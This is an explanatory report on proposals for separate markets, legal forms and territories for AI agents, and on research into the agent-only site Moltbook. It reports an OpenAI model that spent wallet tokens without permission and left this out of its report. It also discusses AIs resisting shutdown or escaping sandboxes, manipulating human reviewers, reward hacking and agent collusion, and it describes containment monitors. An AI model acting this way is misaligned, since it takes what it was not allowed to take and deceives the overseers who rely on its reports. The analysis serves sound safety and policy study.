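# Separate economic and legal domains for autonomous AI agents

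## What does it mean to give AI agents a separate domain?

A separate domain for AI agents is a market, legal form, zone or territory in which AI systems act under rules that differ from those of the human society around them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on the world, for example by buying, selling or signing contracts. Proposals range from a digital marketplace with its own currency to a state populated by AIs. Nearly all depend on a host state, the human state that supplies their territory, courts or infrastructure. Even a market that exists only in software runs on computers that are located in some country and use its power grid.

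### Agents that buy and sell

By late 2026, personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots shop for ordinary users, according to *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026), and a Mastercard tool called Agent Pay lets them pay retailers and settle parking tickets. In a Mastercard video, a granola bar maker gives her agent $400 to spend on images, music, a script and advertising. Other agents buy mainly from software. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis for x402, a protocol through which programs pay for online services. A developer loads a wallet with money, and the agent spends it without a person approving each purchase. On one blockchain network, Base, programs had made only about 1,500 x402 payments in total by the middle of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 they had made over 138 million.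 More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents, so these small ones add up to roughly $12 million at most. Agents also take on long pieces of skilled work. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of software task that an agent completes half the time, measured in hours of a human expert's time. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Those tasks are tidy and self-contained, and METR finds that agents do worse on messier work.

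Rules for commerce assume a person on each side of a deal. Others can check who that person is, work out what they meant, and demand redress if something goes wrong. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* points out that agents fit none of these assumptions neatly. Contract doctrine also developed around acts such as browsing, clicking and checking out, and Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* describes how agents spread those acts across time and systems. An owner might set a budget on Monday, the agent might choose a seller on Thursday, and the seller's software might attach terms that neither owner reads. It is hard to say at which point the agent's owner agreed to anything.

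Competition law raises a related problem. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that is told to find the lowest price and agrees with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. Human buyers who did this would be running a cartel, but the agents could do it without any human choosing to. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners, notes that a single deployment can also fall under data protection, financial, consumer and cybersecurity rules at once.

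Lawyers disagree about how serious this is. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* predicts costly and fragmented rulings, because courts will have to use doctrines that weren't designed for autonomous agents. The Association's business is resolving disputes, so it has a stake in the problem it describes. *Autonomous systems* (Zhai, 2026) concludes that existing contract law is flexible enough to deal with the legal status of such systems, the validity of their contracts and their unexpected outputs.

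Zhai seems to have the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether a contract is valid. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law has already drafted a workable answer, the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under it, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract merely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system, and a surprising result alone does not change this. An optional article prevents the other party from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this. But a model law binds nobody until a state enacts it. The drafters also noted that automated contracting was then used mainly for routine, low-risk transactions, often on platforms whose rules both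 parties had accepted in advance. Their solution also depends on there being a person behind every agent who can be found.

### Legal personhood

That assumption matters because agents lack legal personhood, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. Humans have it from birth, and corporations get it by registration. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes building agent commerce on blockchains, states that an agent cannot open a bank account or enter a binding agreement without a legal entity to sponsor it, and that even an agent inside a shell company depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

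Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, although the airline's terms allowed no retroactive refund. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*, the airline argued that the law should treat the chatbot as separate from the company and hold the chatbot responsible for the mistake. The Canadian tribunal disagreed and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. If the defence had succeeded, the customer would have had a claim against a chatbot with no money. Personhood would let an agent hold assets and answer for its own debts, but it could also let the agent's owner avoid liability for those debts.

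The law can recognize AI agents without making them persons. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register in which each AI system is a legal object, closer to a ship or a car than to a company, with one or more identified legal persons attached to it. It argues that no legal or economic system with both human and machine participants can keep working without something like this register. This strong claim is hard to reconcile with Zhai's. The two may be closer than they look, though, because contract law can be adequate in principle and still be useless to a claimant who cannot find out whose agent caused the loss.

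### Whose law applies

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over people, property and events. Kaczorowska-Ireland's *Jurisdiction* defines it as the competence to make, apply and enforce rules. According to The ALI Adviser, the American Law Institute, a body of US lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements, divides it the same way. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to judge disputes, and jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience, for instance by seizing a bank account.

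Suppose a woman in country A tells her agent to buy a set of medical images. It finds an agent working for a company in country B, and the two negotiate and close the deal on a rented server in country C. The images turn out to be fakes. Country C could claim jurisdiction because the bargaining took place on its territory, country B because the seller is one of its companies, and country A because one of its nationals suffered the loss at home. Section 402 of the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* recognises all three grounds. It allows a state, within limits, to apply its law to conduct on its territory, to the activities of its nationals anywhere, and to conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. The sections of the Fourth Restatement reprinted in the online casebook H2O keep both territory and effects as grounds.

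Having three possible lawmakers is a problem because often none of them can enforce its rules alone. Opinio Juris' *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018) explains that a state may make rules wherever it has a "genuine connection" with the matter, but can enforce them only within its own borders. A court in country A might find for the buyer but be unable to reach the seller's money in B or inspect the server in C unless those states chose to help.

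Private international law determines which state's law applies when a case crosses borders (Ruhl, *Regulating Contracts across Borders*). Its rules look for a connecting factor, such as where a party lives or where the parties made the contract. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), which drafts treaties in this field, is unsure how well these factors will keep working. Its *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026) lists two questions among those still open: where the parties to an automated contract are located, and which factor should decide when the contract names no law or court. The Conference's staff offered no solution and proposed to continue monitoring.

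A clause choosing the law of country B would have spared the buyer and the seller much of this trouble, but not all of it. HCCH also leaves open how far mandatory consumer protection rules override the parties' choice. Under the European Union's Rome I Regulation, a party can sometimes rely on the law of its home country to show that it never consented. And a private agreement does not bind tax authorities or prosecutors.

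### Economic, legal and territorial separation

A separate domain could reduce this confusion, because every agent inside it would act under one known set of rules wherever its owner lives. How far it can do so depends on which of the state's powers it changes.

Economic separation changes the least. Agents get their own market or currency, but their legal status doesn't change. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. The platform's operator sets the platform's rules, and the ordinary courts keep their powers. Some economic separation is under way for engineering reasons. Search engines, browsers and phone lines are designed for people working at human speed, and companies are building replacements for agents (PYMNTS, *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI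 Agents Their Own Internet*, 2026).

In legal separation, a state changes its laws, either by creating a new kind of legal entity for agents or for companies that agents run, or by setting up a zone with special rules and perhaps special courts. Proposals in Argentina and the US state of Delaware take this approach. The state still enforces the special rules and can repeal them.

Territorial separation would give AIs their own land or, in the boldest version, their own state. It is the only one of the three arrangements that would give AIs the power to enforce rules, and therefore the only one in which humans would need the AIs' consent, or force, to re-enter the domain.

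Every such domain has some degree of permeability, the extent to which events inside it can affect the outside and vice versa. If agents trade in tokens that nobody can exchange for dollars, a collapse in the tokens' price hurts few people outside. If anyone can exchange them at any moment, the losses fall directly on the owners and whoever lent them money. Legal and territorial domains are permeable too. A company in a special zone may sell to customers beyond it, and an AI territory with an internet connection could reach almost anywhere. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a perfectly sealed domain would be useless, since the agents' work is valuable only if some of it gets out. They add that no single firm or government controls a market's permeability. It results from many separate decisions about which systems to connect, and they expect those decisions to produce a highly permeable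 agent economy unless somebody coordinates a different result.

### Two aims

People favour separation for one of two reasons, which call for different designs. One is to contain accidents. On this view, agents serve human owners, and the harm comes from mistakes, shortcuts or many agents reacting to one another faster than anyone can follow. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a small example. An OpenAI research model had a coding task but no money to pay the fees, so it searched 362 wallet addresses, found one with enough test tokens and spent them without permission, though they were worth next to nothing. In response, OpenAI now keeps models off the internet during similar tests, which is itself a kind of separation.

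The other aim is to prevent conflict with AIs that have goals of their own. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, consider future systems that outperform humans at most or all tasks and pursue goals that humans do not share. Humans would want to switch such a system off, and the system would have reason to prevent them. The danger comes from this conflict of interests and would remain even if all software worked as its makers intended.

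A design that contains accidents well can fail to give AIs a reason not to fight, and the reverse is also true. A sandbox is good protection against accidents if nobody can convert its currency, its owners are liable for every loss, and its operator can halt all trade within seconds. But it offers almost nothing to an AI with its own goals, because the AI keeps what it earns only as long as the operator allows. Its reasons to resist or escape are as strong as they were before. A territory where AIs hold secure property and the host state has bound itself to stay out might give them something to lose by fighting. But it would contain accidents poorly, since no inspector could enter and no human could stop a process that had gone wrong until its effects had crossed the border. Both results depend on the host state's power to intervene, which helps contain accidents but threatens whatever the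 AIs have earned.

The aims are easier to tell apart in theory than in any particular incident. The OpenAI model was completing its assigned task, and the episode can be explained without assuming it had goals of its own. Yet it looked for a way around an obstacle, then left the spending out of its final report. A barrier meant to contain accidents therefore has to withstand some deliberate searching for gaps, even when every agent behind it works for a human owner.

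The opposite option is full integration, in which agents trade in ordinary markets under ordinary law and a person already subject to that law is responsible for each agent, as in the UNCITRAL model. Salib and Goldstein would extend integration to AIs with their own goals by giving them the right to make contracts, hold property and sue over certain wrongs within the legal system humans use.

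## How would a sandboxed economy for AI agents work?

Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by their origin and their permeability. An economy is intentional if somebody built it for a purpose, and spontaneous if it grew out of many separate decisions to deploy agents. Either kind can be open to the human economy or closed to it, which gives four combinations. If an agent economy is spontaneous and open, it could become fully integrated with the human economy without anyone choosing that outcome.

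| Origin | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Agents trade in ordinary markets with ordinary money | Agents trade mainly with one another because dealing with humans is impractical |
| Intentional | A designed market with controlled links to the human economy | A sealed environment for experiments |

Tomašev and colleagues expect the default outcome to be a spontaneous and fully permeable economy, in which agents take part in the existing human one. Shopping agents already do this, because they spend ordinary money.

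Incentives also favour openness, because a shop that refuses to deal with outside agents loses their business at once, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer economy. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective action problem and think it makes a deliberate barrier hard to build. They still want one, with controlled links to the outside. How well it protected people would depend partly on the size of the sandbox market. If most economic activity ran through the sandbox, a crisis there would hurt nearly everyone, however good the controls were.

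### A separate currency

In a designed sandbox, agents could pay one another in their own currency. Owners might exchange dollars for it to buy their agents computing time, and agents might exchange some of their earnings for dollars to act in the outside world. The exchange rules would largely determine how permeable the sandbox is. Tomašev and colleagues want these exchanges regulated, possibly with human oversight. They draw on community currencies, which local groups, companies or public bodies issue to encourage trade among members. Some of these currencies can't be converted at all, and others can be converted only up to a low limit.

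*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agent payments, shows what a controlled gate might look like in software. Every payment has to pass eight checks, including a limit per transaction, a list of approved recipients and an overall budget. The software sends any payment that fails a check to the owner's device for approval. Raising a spending limit requires the owner's biometric confirmation.

A limit on the total flow between the two economies would instead cap how much real money owners could send into the sandbox before its operator fixed a fault. Suppose one token exchanges for one dollar, and no more than $2 million a day can cross in either direction. A faulty forecast leaves a group of agents owing other agents 50 million tokens they don't have, and their owners try to cover the debt by sending dollars in. If the operator takes three days to find the fault and cancel the affected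 trades, the owners will have sent at most $6 million. The other 44 million tokens of debt exist only on the sandbox's ledger, and the operator can erase them.

Now suppose these agents had also borrowed $30 million from outside lenders, with their tokens as security. The agents have spent the money on rented servers and cannot repay it, and the tokens are now worthless. The lenders lose $30 million, which brings the possible outside loss to $36 million. A tighter cap would not have reduced the lenders' loss, because the loans never went through the exchange. To limit such losses, the rules would also have to restrict outside credit, for example by forbidding lenders to accept tokens as security.

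A cap on conversion has other weaknesses. When the token price falls, anyone who planned to spend tokens outside is poorer, even if they can convert them. Agents that expect the cap to be reached also have a reason to convert early, which could start the rush the cap was meant to slow. The cap also holds back useful earnings along with losses. Some governments accept a similar tradeoff when they limit how much oil money enters the national budget each year.

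### How a crash gets out

Tomašev and colleagues use the flash crash of 6 May 2010 as their example of contagion. US share and futures prices collapsed that day and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account. At 2.32 pm, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The group's algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

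Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts at first, then began passing them back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that algorithms traded 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds, with a net change of 200. Trades like these raised the volume, which set the selling algorithm's pace.

The fall spread to the share market as traders profited from the price gap between the two markets by buying the cheaper futures and selling the matching shares, which pushed share prices down. At 2.45 pm an automatic safeguard stopped futures trading for five seconds, and futures prices soon began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling. Between 2.40 and 3.00 pm, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2.40 pm levels.

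Tomašev and colleagues describe the 2010 flash crash as a collapse that trading algorithms triggered. A selling algorithm did trigger it, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order to sell 75,000. A single crude program can therefore cause this kind of crash when there are too few buyers, even without sophisticated agents.

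The way the fall spread is more worrying for a sandbox. A pause in one market did not protect the other, because traders pursuing an ordinary profit connected the two. An exchange cap would limit that sort of trade across the sandbox's border. But outsiders could still bet dollars on the token's price without converting any tokens, and the sandbox's operator would have no power to stop them, so permeability is a collective property that the operator cannot set alone.

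Agents built on language models can also destabilize the markets they trade in. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms, each run by a model, selling the same product for up to a year. When customers compared three firms at a time, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, mostly after undercutting one another to below cost, while none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Letting customers compare more prices made the price wars worse. The study ran only three trials of each setting, but the gap between models suggests that a market's stability could change when its participants upgrade their models.

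### Credentials, reputation and credit

Ordinary traders rely on names, licences and track records. Tomašev and colleagues would replace these with verifiable credentials, digital certificates that carry the issuer's cryptographic signature. A marketplace might certify that a seller's agent has completed 500 sales. The seller's agent stores the certificate, and a buyer's agent can check that the signature is genuine, but the buyer still has to trust the marketplace's claim. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, or ban trade with unregistered ones. Zero-knowledge proofs would protect some privacy by letting an agent prove, for example, that it can afford a purchase without revealing its budget.

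Reputation fails if a cheat can easily take on a new identity. Karten and colleagues tested this in a simulated used-car market with twelve sellers, where one dishonest operator controlled several of the sellers and sold bad cars as good ones. A seller's reputation was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When an identity's score dropped below 0.3, the operator retired it and started a new one at 0.8. With nine of the twelve identities, the operator took between 10% and 17% of revenue. Honest sellers kept almost perfect scores while the dishonest ones fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers did not consistently use the scores to tell them apart.

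The remedy is to attach an agent's record to its principal, the person or company it acts for, so that any new identity would begin with the principal's history. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) likewise proposes that payment systems tie every agent to a principal.

Identifying agents would also make it possible to pay each one for its part in a shared task. Suppose a user asks one agent for a market report. That agent hires a second to analyse the figures, the second buys data from a third, and the third uses a fourth to clean it. The user sees only the first agent, but Tomašev and colleagues want the system to trace credit for the result along the whole chain, so that every agent has a reason to do its part well and to specialise in what it does best. Dividing the credit is difficult because, if the report needed all four agents, each could claim to be responsible for the report's full value.

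Such incentives work only if the software applies the rules participants think it does. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) describes a platform with 22 agents, run by the paper's first author, where the code for a bonus included conditions that its announcement had not described.

### An auction with equal budgets

A market with reliable identities can still favour whoever has the most money or the best agent. To counter this, Tomašev and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of an auction to divide up the resources of a desert island. *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* explains that everyone has the same amount to bid with, and the auctioneer keeps dividing the lots until everything sells and nobody wants to repeat the process. The result passes the "envy test" if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own.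 In the sandbox, each user would receive the same amount of agent currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue.

For example, two users, Ana and Ben, might each have 100 tokens to spend in an auction and no other use for them. The auctioneer offers 12 hours of fast computing and 16 searches of a medical database, and can sell fractions of either. Ana values an hour of computing at 4 points, and Ben values it at 2. Both value a search at 1 point.

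Both goods start at 5 tokens each. An hour gives either user more points per token than a search does, so the two agents request 40 hours in total, and the auctioneer raises the price of an hour. At 10 tokens an hour, Ana's agent still requests only computing and buys 10 hours. Ben's agent gets equal value per token from both goods, and it buys the remaining 2 hours for 20 tokens and all 16 searches for 80. Everything has sold, and neither user has any tokens left.

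Ana's bundle is worth 40 points to her, and Ben's would be worth 24 (8 from the 2 hours and 16 from the searches). Ben values both bundles at 20 points. Neither would gain by swapping, so the auction passes the envy test. It also improves on dividing both goods evenly, which would have given Ana 32 points and Ben 20.

Tomašev and colleagues concede that equal budgets may not produce equal chances, because a more capable agent might bid more cleverly or get more out of the resources it wins. Suppose Ben's agent works out how much Ana wants computing, and bids as if an hour of computing were worth almost four searches to Ben. The price of an hour rises to about 12.5 tokens, and the price of a search falls to about 3.1. Ana can now afford only about 8 hours.

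| Division | Ana receives | Ben receives | Ana's points | Ben's points | Passes the envy test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 6 hours, 8 searches | 6 hours, 8 searches | 32 | 20 | Yes |
| Honest auction | 10 hours | 2 hours, 16 searches | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| Ben's agent bids strategically | About 8 hours | About 4 hours, 16 searches | About 32 | About 24 | Yes |

Ben gains 4 points and Ana loses 8, yet the result still passes the test, because Ana values Ben's new bundle no more highly than her own. The course notes in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) give a related two-person example, in which different sets of prices pass the test, but how well off each person is depends on which set is used. The test rules out some unfair divisions but leaves open which of the others to choose. What it measures is also disputed. *Reformulating Equality of Resources*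 argues that Dworkin was imprecise about the test itself and about which preferences it should use.

Small advantages in negotiation could add up in a real sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, and they expect agents to negotiate far more often than people do. People who have no agent, or do not want one, would not be represented unless someone added another way to represent them.

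The auction is still a reasonable way to share resources that a public body already controls, such as time on a national computing cluster. It is a much weaker protection against inequality between users, because it equalises only their currency.

### Paying agents for public goals

The operator of a sandbox could also decide which activities earn money. Tomašev and colleagues, drawing on work by the economist Mariana Mazzucato, describe a "mission economy" in which agents earn currency for contributing to a shared objective. They suggest starting with small pilots, such as running a university campus's energy grid, managing a city's delivery vehicles or allocating water in a farming district.

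In the water pilot, each farm's agent might earn tokens for every cubic metre it saves. An agent could earn them by repairing a leak, but it could earn just as many by pumping water from an unmetered well. This is reward hacking, in which a system collects a reward without achieving the reward's purpose, and Tomašev and colleagues list it among the problems to solve.

They also repeat two general objections to mission-oriented policy, that it favours the organisations and solutions its planners already have in mind and that progress on one goal can damage another. Tomašev and colleagues reply that the market should pay for outcomes and leave the method open. That deals with the first objection but makes it more important to measure outcomes well, and the farm's agent was exploiting a fault in the measurement. A mission economy therefore seems best suited to goals that are easy to measure.

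### Stricter containment

A few months later, in *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) applied the sandbox to a harder problem, the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means a single system that can do any task humans routinely do. They argue that this ability might first appear in a network of more limited agents that hire one another, which they call a "patchwork AGI". For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the numbers, another analyse them and a coordinator write the report. No developer would have tested the whole network, and it might become dangerously capable without anyone noticing.

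Part of the case for this is out of date. The paper said most models could complete only software tasks under three hours long, but the best agents can now complete tasks longer than METR's tests can reliably measure. That progress makes it more likely that general ability will arrive in a single system. The economic argument has held up better. If cheap specialist agents are good enough for most tasks, people will keep connecting them.

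*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of defence: the design of the market, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The market would be separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and humans would check their outputs before the outputs affected the real world. The market's operator could charge a tiny tax on each interaction to discourage floods of messages. An agent would have to put down a deposit before doing high-stakes work, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Circuit breakers would respond to warning signs in stages, from slowing one group of agents to pausing all non-essential activity.

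Every channel that makes the market useful to the outside world is also a way for something dangerous to get out, which the proposal calls the "leakage problem." Human checks may not prevent this, because a capable system could manipulate the reviewers or send them more than they can read. The proposal recommends starting with narrow, controllable uses and acknowledges that many of its measures are not yet fully developed.

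They expect the layers to be robust together if their failures are largely unrelated. That independence is doubtful if the overseers run on the same models as the traders, because a trick that fools one may fool the other. The central machinery is another weak point. *Virtual Agent Economies* favoured identifiers that agents or their owners control without a central authority, whereas the later proposal has a central directory that links every agent to its owner's verified legal identity. This makes it harder to escape a bad record, but whoever takes over the directory, the overseers and the circuit breakers controls the whole market. The later proposal lists the patchwork AGI itself among the parties that might do this.

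All these measures are meant to contain accidents, but some would give an AI with its own goals more reason to leave. Monitors would keep their triggers secret so that agents couldn't stay just below them. The operator could seize deposits and would try to stop any group of agents from accumulating too much power or computing capacity.

### Agents that can be copied

Deposits, reputations and equal budgets come from human institutions, and humans cannot duplicate themselves. Gurney and Morstatter (2026) argue in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that this limits how well such institutions will fit AI agents. An ordinary service contract combines a lasting identity, a skill, a duty to do the work, liability and a right to payment, because one person holds all of them. With software, someone can copy the skill without taking on the debts.

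Gurney and Morstatter ran a simulation to show that the economic status of a copied agent depends on the rules of the economy. Sixteen route-planning agents and sixteen exact copies served eight customers, who posted 64 tasks. Under the first set of rules, each copy was a new supplier that owned its skill and earned its own pay. The second set treated copies as extra capacity that the original owner licensed, with a temporary worker created for each task and removed afterward. Under the third, a copy was a successor that shared its lineage's duty to perform each task but did not inherit the original's money. The agents did identical work in all three cases, but the economy had 40 participants under the first and third sets of rules, and 24 participants plus 64 temporary workers under the second.

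The choice of rules would change the result of Ana and Ben's auction. If the sandbox gives every agent a budget and Ben registers a copy of his agent, he has 200 tokens to Ana's 100. Even if everyone bids honestly, the price of an hour rises to 15 tokens. Ana gets 6⅔ hours, which she values at about 27 points, but she would value Ben's bundle at about 37. Although every agent had the same budget, the auction fails the envy test.

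To handle cases like Ben's, Tomašev and colleagues would tie some allocations to proof of personhood, a credential showing that a unique human is behind an account. Proof-of-personhood systems check a person's connections to other verified people or scan the person's iris. If the budget were set per human, extra copies of an agent wouldn't collect more tokens.

Proof of personhood does not help with agents that operate independently of individual humans, and Tomašev and colleagues expect large numbers of these. The sandbox's designers would have to decide whether a copy of such an agent is a new claimant, and whether it inherits the original's debts and reputation. Gurney and Morstatter show that several answers can be implemented in working software. Their simulation does not show which answers would work under less favorable conditions, because every task in it succeeded and no agent had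 any reason to copy itself to escape a debt.

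## What have AI-only platforms and markets shown so far?

The best-documented attempt at a domain for AI agents alone is Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026. Its design is copied from Reddit, with agents posting in topic-based communities, commenting on one another's posts and voting them up or down. Humans can read the site, but its rules let only AI agents post, according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

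*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. Its owner runs it with OpenClaw, an open-source program that works in the background on the owner's computer, and adds Moltbook to the agent's skills. The owner then confirms the registration by email and with a post on X. After that, the agent regularly fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. So even when everyone followed the rules, a person had set up each agent and the site's operator had written its routine.

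### The people behind the agents

Soon after its launch, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found that outsiders could access its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook did not limit how many agents one person could register and could not check whether an "agent" was an AI. People could post as agents, and for a time an outsider could take over any account or rewrite existing posts. The operator fixed the flaws within hours of hearing about them, but this left it unclear who had written the existing posts. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether a given post came from an agent or from a person posing as one.

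Most of the 1.5 million registered agents never posted or commented. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers eight months of activity, up to 6 October 2026, and counts 184,909 agents that did, about 12% of those registered.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, almost all of them to exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. This differs from Wiz's figure of 88 agents per owner, but the two aren't directly comparable. Wiz counted every registered agent at the end of January, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues counted profiles with a linked X account up to early March. The one-to-one match also doesn't rule out large operators, because one person can open many X accounts. About 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no description, which is how accounts made in bulk might look.

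### Sorting human prompts from scheduled posts

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human-driven from autonomous activity by the timing of posts. An agent left to itself wakes on a schedule, at first every four hours or more, so its posts should be fairly evenly spaced. Posts prompted by a person come at irregular times. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average, a ratio called the coefficient of variation. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 14.5 hours have the same average but give about 1.5. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced.

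The data covered 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first fourteen days. Of the 9,838 accounts that posted often enough to classify, 15.3% were judged autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% somewhere in between.

Li also looked for the origins of six themes that had drawn attention to the site, including claims of consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and manifestos against humanity. None began with a clearly autonomous account, and three began with accounts that posted irregularly. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account in the ambiguous middle range, but Li attributes the theme to humans because its share of posts fell sevenfold after the site went offline and restarted. Agents talked about "my human" because Moltbook's own instructions had suggested it.

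The shares are much less certain than their decimals suggest. The method leaves out 82% of authors, who posted too rarely to classify, and Li had no posts of known origin to test it on. Li's main check was the restart, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand because Moltbook had reset every agent's login. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, which would fit human-run agents returning first. But to explain why the autonomous share jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart, Li says that scheduled agents returned first, without their owners' help. These two explanations contradict each other. Li also gives the length of the outage as 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart.

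Irregular timing has causes other than a human prompt. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their study and found that 99 of them acted irregularly, in bursts far too fast for a person. One performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of about a hundredth of a second. They counted comments as well as posts, while Li used only posts. They also found that on 5 February, in the middle of Li's fourteen days, Moltbook changed the checking interval from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every check for five days before the change and five days after would have a coefficient of variation of about 1.2, so Li's method would label it human-influenced even if no person had intervened.

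*The Moltbook Illusion* therefore probably overstates how many accounts people were prompting by hand. Its more modest conclusion, that the famous posts are poor evidence of what agents do when left alone, is better supported. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites a finding that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which also suggests human involvement. Even this is ambiguous, because OpenClaw runs on owners' own machines, which some presumably switch off at night.

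### Concentration and harmful posts

Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a single operator running a script.

Attention was just as uneven. Li and colleagues studied 122,438 posts from roughly the first week and describe a network with a few prominent hubs and little back-and-forth between pairs of agents. They also cite a finding that the top 10% of posts took 96.64% of all upvotes. A single community held 63% of the 1.3 million posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected over 40 days, and almost two thirds of that community's posts were automated attempts to create cryptocurrency tokens.

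De Marzo and colleagues analysed 4.2 million Moltbook posts and found many of the statistical patterns known from Reddit and Twitter. On all three platforms, for example, a few posts attract huge discussions while most attract almost none. The clearest difference was in voting, with agents commenting on many posts that they did not upvote. A post with ten times as many comments gets about six times as many upvotes on Moltbook, compared with roughly ten times as many on Reddit.

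Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, measured toxicity in 44,411 posts from before 1 February. They used a language model to label every post, after checking it on a sample of 381, where it agreed with human labels 92% of the time. The model rated 73% of all posts as safe, including 93% of those about technology but only 40% of those about politics. Harmful posts peaked at 67% during one hour on 31 January. A single agent could flood the site with posts. One cluster of 4,535 nearly identical posts appeared at intervals of less than ten seconds.

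Zerhoudi and colleagues extended these labels to 2.5 million posts and comments by matching each item to the most similar labelled posts. They rated 27.6% as toxic, manipulative or malicious, against about 19% in the original set. Some of the increase may come from the method. By their count only 0.2% of political items were safe, and a fall from 40% within weeks is hard to believe. Their figures on who produced the harmful material are more informative. Ten accounts out of some 30,000 wrote a fifth of it, and voting did not restrain them, since they received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

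### Did lasting institutions form?

*The Moltbook Files* also repeats a claim that the platform reached "complex institutions and conflicts" within five days. By then the agents had communities, a religion and a self-declared king. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the site's institutions mostly did not function. The travel community contained no posts about travel. More than 91% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started, and only 3.3% of links between agents went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Of the agents that had acted at least five times, 93% had become inactive before the 40 days were over.

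Data from a longer period show the same pattern. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell to less than a tenth of that. The site was still gaining about 10,000 posts a day in October.

Moltbook's operator, by contrast, could change agents' behaviour very quickly. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the platform's instruction files with what the agents did before and after each change. When the operator capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell by 88%. A ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community cut such posts by 83%. General encouragement to upvote good posts had little effect when it was in a reference document, but upvotes on comments rose slightly after the operator made upvoting a step in the checklist.

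These are before-and-after comparisons without a control group, and much else on the site was changing at the time. The effect of the cryptocurrency ban also faded. Cryptocurrency posts rose to 53% of posts in the main community after the operator loosened the rules on following other agents and added a verification puzzle. Still, the order on Moltbook came from the operator's software and checklists, and hardly at all from customs among the agents. This suggests that an operator can run a sandbox with enforceable limits, but it gives little reason to expect a population of today's agents to police itself.

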